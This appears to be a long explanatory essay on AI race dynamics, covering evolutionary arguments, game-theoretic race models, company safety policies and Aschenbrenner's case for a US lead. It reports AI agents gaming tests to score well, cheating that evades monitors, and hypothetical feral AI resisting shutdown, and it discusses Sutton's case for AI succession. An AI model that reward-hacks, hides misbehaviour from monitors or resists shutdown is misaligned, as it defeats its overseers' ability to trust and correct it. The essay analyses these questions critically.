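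Selection might favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which this happens when the mixture grows faster in the long run than either behaviour alone. Under other conditions in the model, selection favours no alignment at all.

### When Hendrycks would be right

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks would be right if AI "went feral", like a domestic animal that escapes and starts choosing its own mates. AI systems would have to copy themselves without human supervision, with some variation between the copies, and compete over many generations for resources such as money and computing power. In those conditions they might well come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Human error could create those conditions, or somebody could create them on purpose. The computer scientist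 Pedro Domingos has imagined an army breeding the "ultimate soldier" by letting millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes them.

Boudry and Friederich don't think that self-improving AI would necessarily be subject to blind selection, because a very intelligent system could plan its successors. That is right, but it offers people little comfort. Dogs suit us because we bred them, and AI systems may likewise breed successors that suit themselves rather than us.

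They also stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred fighting dogs and could breed AI for war. Dogs still bite occasionally because breeders have never entirely removed their wolf traits. AI isn't descended from wild animals, but, as Wright suggested, it may have picked up some of our traits from our writing.

Friederich worries about AI more than Boudry does, but writing the paper brought their views closer. Friederich now worries less about the evolutionary danger, though he still fears other kinds of AI disaster, and Boudry takes that danger more seriously than before. It remains open whether AI development is more like breeding or blind selection. People choose which systems to build and sell, but they do so under pressure and based on what they can measure.

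### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often AI agents exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the results for 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and two of Anthropic's Claude models cheated in 4.1 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

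These figures show that current models vary enormously in how often they cheat, a trait that matters for Hendrycks's argument. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available and doesn't cheat often, so frequent cheating is not an unavoidable result of capability. This is encouraging for Boudry and Friederich, because developers can breed for honesty only if honest models are possible.

But we can't tell from the spread what caused it. OpenAI may have trained its model hard against cheating, or the difference may come from something else in how the companies build their models. To find out whether developers are selecting against cheating, we would need results for several generations of each company's models, and we would need to know something about how the company trained them. To test Hendrycks's prediction, we would also need to know whether models that cheat gain or lose customers.

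Companies also can't be sorted simply into careful and careless ones, because the rankings change with the test, as Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* points out. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best when Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material the models had to process, with attacks succeeding only 2.3 percent of the time.

A low rate could also mean that a model cheats in ways nobody has noticed. In a separate study, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treated its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the AI monitoring the tests may have missed some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, warned that its figures show only what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. Less cheating also may not mean less harm, since AISI expects more capable models to find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage, according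 to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

ITHome's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* mentions research by Anthropic, published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in worse ways. Developers who accidentally reward cheating may therefore also cause more serious misbehavior.

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. It could help, because buyers can reject a dishonest model only if they can recognise one. But it will also reward companies for doing well on Gray Swan's tests, and models that do well on tests may still behave badly in use, just as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests but polluted more on the road.

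### Should we welcome our successors?

Some people expect AI to displace us and think we should welcome it. The best-known defender of this view is probably Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, the podcast host who had criticised Andreessen, Sutton argued that "succession" is inevitable. He said that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. These beings might be AI systems or people with technologically enhanced minds.

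In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, Sutton calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says we should embrace it with courage and pride. In the interview he described the step as a move away from natural selection. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. We understand the things we design, he said, so we can change them in new ways and at different speeds. As Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out, nobody understands today's models in that way, though that may change.

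Patel accepted all four steps, and they are plausible enough. But none of them includes a timeframe, and the inevitability premise is about what will happen soon. The first step is also weaker than it seems, because countries can restrict a dangerous technology without sharing a view of humanity's future. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons despite their many other disagreements. Similar agreements on AI might only delay succession, but a delay of a century would matter a great deal to people alive today.

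Sutton acknowledges that succession could go well or badly, even if it is inevitable. Patel said that counting AI as our offspring would not be enough reason to hand it power, since we would not want to hand power to future humans if we thought they would be Nazis. He compared AI to a child whom we should bring up with good values, even if we can't plan its life. Sutton replied that humanity's record is poor and that we should not feel entitled to control the future. He also said that change should be voluntary. A race fits badly with that condition because it gives most people no say.

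An outcome isn't good just because natural selection is likely to produce it. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, which in lions includes killing cubs. Hendrycks adds that it left people with an appetite for sugar that makes many of us ill and a tendency to distrust strangers. Doctors expect bacteria to evolve resistance to antibiotics, so they use antibiotics sparingly. Similarly, someone who believes that ruthless AI will win an unrestrained competition can try to restrain the competition. Hendrycks thinks this might benefit the AI systems too, since they could otherwise end up in endless conflict with one another.

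Sutton has a better argument that does not depend on evolution. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. If such systems have interests, this is a serious objection to controlling them for our benefit. Hendrycks wants to withhold rights from AI for several decades, but he also wants developers to avoid building AI that can suffer, which would prevent much of the conflict. A duty to treat AI systems well once they exist is no reason to hurry to create them.

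Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, rejects succession, arguing that a machine without a nervous system can't feel pain or love and so can't develop a trustworthy sense of right and wrong. This depends on a disputed claim about what machines can feel, but one can think racing is a bad way to choose a successor without settling that question. Hendrycks argues that even someone who wants AI to spread across the universe should be patient, because going slowly would mean losing at most a few galaxies a year, while a botched start could ruin everything that came after it.

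## Racing to the Precipice: a model of rivals who skimp on safety

Hendrycks imagined military commanders who accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI because they would otherwise certainly lose the war. Ten years earlier, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman tried to calculate how much safety competitors in that position would give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins, and teams that take less care over safety work faster. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper, and a journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016. Most later modellers of AI races start from it or dispute it.

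### How the model works

Each team has a capability, *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the rough inequality for when hurrying is worthwhile, *e* corresponds to *V*/*C*, which is how bad losing is compared with a catastrophe.

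Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety altogether, so capability matters more than risk-taking when *µ* is high.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. With no information, a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own. With private information, it knows only its own. With public information, it knows every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their staff and budgets but not how hard AI would be to build.

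In each case they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows anything. Suppose there are *n* teams and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success by *e*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

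*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses *s* = *x*/*K*, where *K* = 1 + *e* × (*n* − 1), again up to 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. When all capabilities are public, only the gap between the two most capable teams matters. If the gap is Δ, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, which is just low enough to stop the second team from trying to overtake it.

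Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the probability of disaster:

| What teams know | If *µ* is low | If *µ* is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), for *µ* < *en* | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*K*), for *µ* < *K* | *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), for *µ* < *e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |

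### Two teams

Suppose two teams, North and South, have enmity 1 and capabilities that could be anything from 0 to 2. North's capability is 1.5 and South's is 1.2.

If neither knows this, the formula gives *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1. Both take every precaution, North wins by 0.5 to 0.2, and there is no disaster.

If each knows only its own capability, *K* is 2, so North chooses 1.5/2 = 0.75 and South chooses 0.6. North wins again, but the chance of disaster is now 25 percent.

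If North and South each know both numbers, North knows that South is only 0.3 behind. If North chose a safety level of 0.5, South could win by choosing any level below 0.2. At enmity 1, South prefers even a small chance of success to letting North win. North therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, where South can no longer get ahead, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

North wins in all three cases, so the cuts don't change who gets the prize. These two teams are unusually close, and the average over all possible pairs is less extreme: 0 percent with no information, 33 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information.

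The same formulas show what happens when one condition changes at a time:

| Case | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Maximum capability halved, to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Maximum capability doubled, to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.01 | 0% | 9% | 0.5% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking a risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds in its model that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. In the Armstrong model, however, extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams cut corners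 and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

Danger also falls as capability becomes more important. How important it is depends on the technology and is hard to change, though Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research towards approaches where recklessness gains little. They thought enmity would be easier to reduce, through trust, joint projects or shared discoveries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model by having companies promise to share any enormous profit they make, which would make losing less bad.

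Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing. With high enmity, it is most dangerous when they know everything, because a leader can then see a rival close behind. People have often cited this as a warning against openness, but the last row of the table shows that the effect of openness depends heavily on enmity. Someone who thinks a disaster would be a hundred times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.01. For teams like that, public information is much safer than private information, because a team that can see it is behind lets the leader finish carefully. A team that can't see its rivals has to worry that an even weaker and more reckless one will win. Armstrong and colleagues noted that the order could reverse in this way, but the reversal gets less attention than the main result.

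Other results come from what the model leaves out. No team can stop or wait, so somebody always builds the AI. A team can always make its AI completely safe by accepting a known reduction in its score, although in reality nobody yet knows how to guarantee the alignment of a superintelligence. The loser's precautions are wasted, whereas in reality a careful company might publish methods that its rivals use. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead.

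### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, changed the last of these assumptions. In their model, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, both states are equally likely to win. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins, as in the original model. With *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent.

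Public information then has two effects. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back on safety. The second effect is stronger in a very decisive race with high enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In a less decisive race, a small cut in safety gains too little to be worthwhile, so public information becomes safer than private information. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate, the change comes at about *m* = 6. Ignorance of one's own capability is still never worse than private information.

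Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. Better information might have prevented the hurry. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 gave the Americans accurate information about a close rival and started the space race. These cases are weak evidence for the model because the researchers chose them to illustrate it. The cases also show states hurrying more clearly than they show states neglecting safety.

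Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement was largely about whether AI is a decisive race in this sense. If a small lead can set off an intelligence explosion that leaves everyone else behind, *m* is high and it may be dangerous for rivals to know how close they are. But if leads don't last, openness is probably safer.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Grace's objection

Before North and South know who is ahead, both would do better to agree on complete safety, because each would keep its even chance of winning and there would be no disaster. But once they can see each other's capabilities, South could win by breaking the agreement. This is the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides that each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed it in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation.

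People who argue that "if we don't build it, they will" usually have this game in mind. Katja Grace, who leads surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts, objected in TIME in 2023 that it may be the wrong game. She wrote that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because someone else might, and because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than they would.

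She had worked out simple versions of the argument in 2022, in AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI*. In her arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. She then added a chance that building destroys everything, which costs both sides 10. Her rules give these average payoffs to you:

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Nobody builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
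|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

With no chance of disaster, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which building is better whatever the rival does. That holds until the chance of disaster reaches 45 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, the better choice is to do what the rival does. Above 90 percent, holding back is better even if the rival builds.

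Those thresholds depend on payoffs that Grace herself says are made up. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general formula. If disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold the game becomes a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts the other. Two governments would then both prefer to stop, provided each could be sure that the other would stop too.

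This is a good reason to doubt that rivals are trapped, but it doesn't show that one of them should hold back alone. In both games the risk is already at its highest once anyone builds, so joining a rival who has started adds nothing to it. On Grace's ice, each extra runner makes a break more likely. Her stronger claim, that going slowly can be best even against a rival who runs, depends on this added risk or something similar.

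Grace gives an example in which your caution also helps your rival. Your rival puts everything into speed, and full safety would reduce your own chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. An unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a 7 percent chance of permanently locking in a mediocre future, but half of your safety work also protects your rival's AI. In her model you should go as slowly as possible, because winning without safety is worse for you than your rival winning with some. An advocate of racing would expect the rival to ignore your safety research, and that would change the result. Grace also imagines her friends replying that even if survival is unlikely, who controls the future matters so much if we do survive that a small improvement could justify racing. She answers that this is complicated and that she needs paper to work it out.

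*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Several cities may be rushing to drag wooden horses through their gates, but this doesn't show whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Similarly, that companies are racing doesn't by itself show that racing is in their interest.

### RAND's version

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) applied the same question to two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both pay a cost, *c*, if either accelerated. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) on average, before subtracting *c*.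 If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game, where neither country benefits from changing its choice alone when both develop normally or both accelerate.

Some invented numbers help here. Let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25, so that accelerating alone gains 20:

| Your choice, rival's choice | Your payoff if *c* = 10 | Your payoff if *c* = 30 |
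|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated, normal | 70 | 50 |
| Normal, accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated, accelerated | 50 | 30 |

In both columns, your best choice is to accelerate if your rival does, because one reckless country is assumed to cause the whole cost. Abraham and colleagues mention that two might cause more, but leave this for later work. If the second country to accelerate added more than 20 to the cost here, you would do better to hold back even if your rival raced. RAND's model supports Grace's claim that the game may not be a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it also supports her stronger claim depends on a number that nobody has measured.

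Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again every round until someone builds AGI. Cooperation can then last if each country threatens to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. The threat works best when AGI is probably far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. It also works only if each country can find out what the other is doing.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine that requirement in two later papers. In the first, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms push a dangerous technology forward until they decide to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If each takes long enough to find out, both may continue until disaster is certain. Faster detection doesn't always help, though, because when firms trust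 each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

The second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. Suppose full speed makes both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year, safety research can keep up with half that speed, and going faster than safety research brings a constant risk of disaster. Half speed is better for both firms if that risk exceeds about 5 percent a year. They will keep to half speed only if neither gains by speeding up alone, which is harder to ensure when firms can hide their best models for a while. The result doesn't depend on goodwill, because these firms care only about their own profits.

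The two papers imply that information about rivals can help or harm safety, depending on what it reveals. Knowing a rival's capability may tempt a company to cut corners, but seeing a rival slow down lets it slow down too. Anyone who uses the 2013 model to argue for secrecy has to consider both effects.

Remarks by two chief executives give some evidence of which game the companies think they are playing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. As *Racing to Ruin* recounts, he said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would prefer to carry on while the others paused. Their answers fit a stag hunt better, though it is easy to promise to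 pause if you don't expect your competitors to do the same.

### Do companies cut safety to keep up?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers paired volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind led people to choose the unsafe option. This resembles the private-information case, in which weak teams take the biggest risks. But the researchers varied a private risk, while the disaster in the Armstrong model hits everybody, and volunteers in an experiment may not behave like people running a company.

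The clearest report of a real company cutting back on safety is about OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had been given only days to examine some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models sooner to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the change "reckless". The reported motive matches the one in the model, but the evidence comes mainly from anonymous insiders. Days of testing are also only a rough measure of safety, since a company can get better at testing.

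Some AI companies' safety policies take their rivals' behavior into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and would first check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor was already putting the world in serious danger, its own models would add little to that danger. The same assumption makes joining a race appear to have no downside in RAND's model. It is hard to defend if an accident is more likely with two companies training dangerous systems than with one.

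Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause if its protections were not ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the commitment was part of its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of capability and the protections each one required. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned about the old policy's shortcomings and wanted more transparency and accountability. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* pointed to competition, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix of commitments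 related to competitors.

Critics disagreed about how bad this was. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was less critical, arguing that openly abandoning a promise is better than quietly breaking it later. The change is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would have predicted, since a company gave up a precaution and cited its rivals as a reason. But dropping a promise to pause is not yet the same as building a less safe model, and the company's explanation should be treated with caution because blaming competitors is more flattering than most alternatives.

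### Restraint and the race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also make AI safer. It hopes for a race to the top, in which a company that adopts good safety practices pressures its rivals to copy them. Customers may prefer a reliable product, researchers may prefer a careful employer, and governments may ask why one company can do what another says is impossible. In the terms of "Racing to the Precipice", safety would then raise a team's score instead of lowering it.

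AI companies have copied some safety measures from each other. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced comparable policies within a year. In late 2026, OpenAI followed Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access from inside the company. But companies can copy a weaker rule as easily as a stronger one, and if the leader in safety drops its promise to pause, its rivals have less reason to make one. The argument also works best for faults that customers notice. A bank will pay more for an AI that doesn't cheat on its work, but it has much less reason to pay for a small reduction in the chance of human extinction, since most of the benefit goes to other people.

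Developers have also shown restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. That June, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although any practical gain in finding them was less clear. The same month, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

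Anthropic gave up some sales for about two months, which is more than a model of pure short-term greed would predict. This fits the Armstrong model better, because in that model a leader far ahead of its rivals can be careful. A better test would be whether a company holds back an AI model when a rival is about to release an equal one. Anthropic's limits on who could use Mythos Preview are also different from slowing the development of its successor.

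The same question arises about the pauses that followed the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026) describes a narrower pause, in which the companies stopped some evaluations while they added monitoring. The pauses did not cover everything, since Nolan also reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

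### Racing because the others are careless

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible as they were.

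El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) lists researchers who left with similar warnings before Coxon, including Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence and complained in 2024 that safety had come second to shiny products. People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff, so it is more telling that two senior Anthropic researchers backed parts of Coxon's account and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into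 the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that within days the heads of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown.

In the model, enmity measures only how much worse a team thinks the world would be if someone else won. A company can have high enmity without hatred or greed, because it cares about safety and doesn't trust its rivals to. It will then cut more corners to stay ahead of them, for the same reason that Grace's runner sprints across the ice. Any number of companies can believe they are the most careful, even though only one can be.

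## Situational Awareness (2024): racing in order to be safe

A company or country that thinks its rivals are careless has a reason to stay ahead of them. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community that wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think someone will build superintelligence anyway, so they would rather their own side did it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the best-known version of this argument as applied to countries. In June 2024, after OpenAI had fired him, he published a 165-page series of essays called "Situational Awareness". The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an AGI investment fund at the same time, which gave him a financial stake in his forecasts. Unlike Andreessen, he thinks superhuman AI could escape human control, and he wants America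 to race partly because of that danger.

### A lead as a reserve of time

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected AGI to take over AI research and produce superintelligence about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that whoever has superintelligence will completely dominate those without it.

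His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's lead of 20 or 30.

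Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome those too, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. This is the most speculative step in his argument. A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect, since a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

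Aschenbrenner then argues that a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a revolt. Robots would obey, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of disloyalty. Aschenbrenner supports democracy because it lets people discover and correct their mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would prevent. He says he isn't assuming that American values are correct. He admits that the Chinese Communist Party might behave responsibly with superintelligence, but he doesn't want to rely on that.

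The last step makes this an argument about safety. Aschenbrenner thinks that the leading country may need to stop for perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure it can control its AI. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. He therefore most fears a close race, in which neither side dares to stop. He wants America to build up a large lead and then "cash in" part of it for safety.

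The model in "Racing to the Precipice" partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a team far ahead of its rivals can be careful. But in that model, the lead comes from capabilities that the teams can't change. A team that got ahead by neglecting safety would have to give up its lead to restore safety.

Much of Aschenbrenner's practical advice avoids this problem. He wants American AI companies to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and he supports restrictions on chip exports. Both measures would preserve a lead without making anyone less careful about alignment, so a reader can support them and still reject the rest of his argument.

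### The entente and the Manhattan Project

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a related strategy in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wanted an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and stop authoritarian countries from getting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. As quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)". As the carrot, it would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his hope for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union broke up.

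Aschenbrenner also wants to offer the losers something, but on different terms. Once America was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. Amodei's entente strategy could make the promise of non-interference harder to believe, because it also involved using AI to defeat censorship in authoritarian countries. Tegmark called that strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests in *The AGI Entente Delusion*.

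In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" the technology. Such a project would be hard to keep secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which the government diverts AI chips to a compound in the desert, which Chinese satellites could easily see. Many of the top researchers the project needed would be Chinese citizens. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union.

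In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman wrote that this kind of thinking had not yet much influenced American military and industrial policy, which aimed for a general technological lead over China. They added that a country can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence.

### Would China wait to lose?

The central argument of "The Manhattan Trap" starts from the premises of people who want to race. If superintelligence would let America disarm China, then China has as much reason to fear an American project as America has to fear a Chinese one. China might attack before the project was finished. It could start with a cyberattack, or fire conventional missiles at data centres, in the hope that America would not respond with nuclear weapons.

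Katzke and Futerman consider how America might race without running this risk. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and America would have little reason to race either. America might keep its progress secret, but it would have to hide enormous data centres, their electricity use and the movements of its researchers. Or China might keep competing instead of attacking because it thought it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a close race, which Aschenbrenner wants to avoid.

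The plan in *Situational Awareness* has a serious problem, because a larger lead gives America more time for safety but also gives China a stronger reason to attack. Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American research, the lead will disappear, and if it can't, it may turn to force.

Aschenbrenner saw part of the problem. He wrote that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", and he wanted to offer China a deal partly to prevent a desperate attack. But he would make the offer only when America was clearly winning, and by then China would have little time to act. China would also have to trust a promise that America could safely break as soon as it had superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is especially plausible when countries can't credibly make such promises. An earlier agreement with inspections might help, but Aschenbrenner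 considers a safety treaty "fanciful".

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to giving one country control of the world. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other. A rival could bribe or blackmail an employee to tamper with the training data, or hack the system so that training quietly went wrong. If that failed, it could attack the cooling system or a nearby power plant, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

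*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the superpowers and could keep the peace if countries managed it carefully. For example, they could build data centres far from cities and state in advance how they would respond to various provocations.

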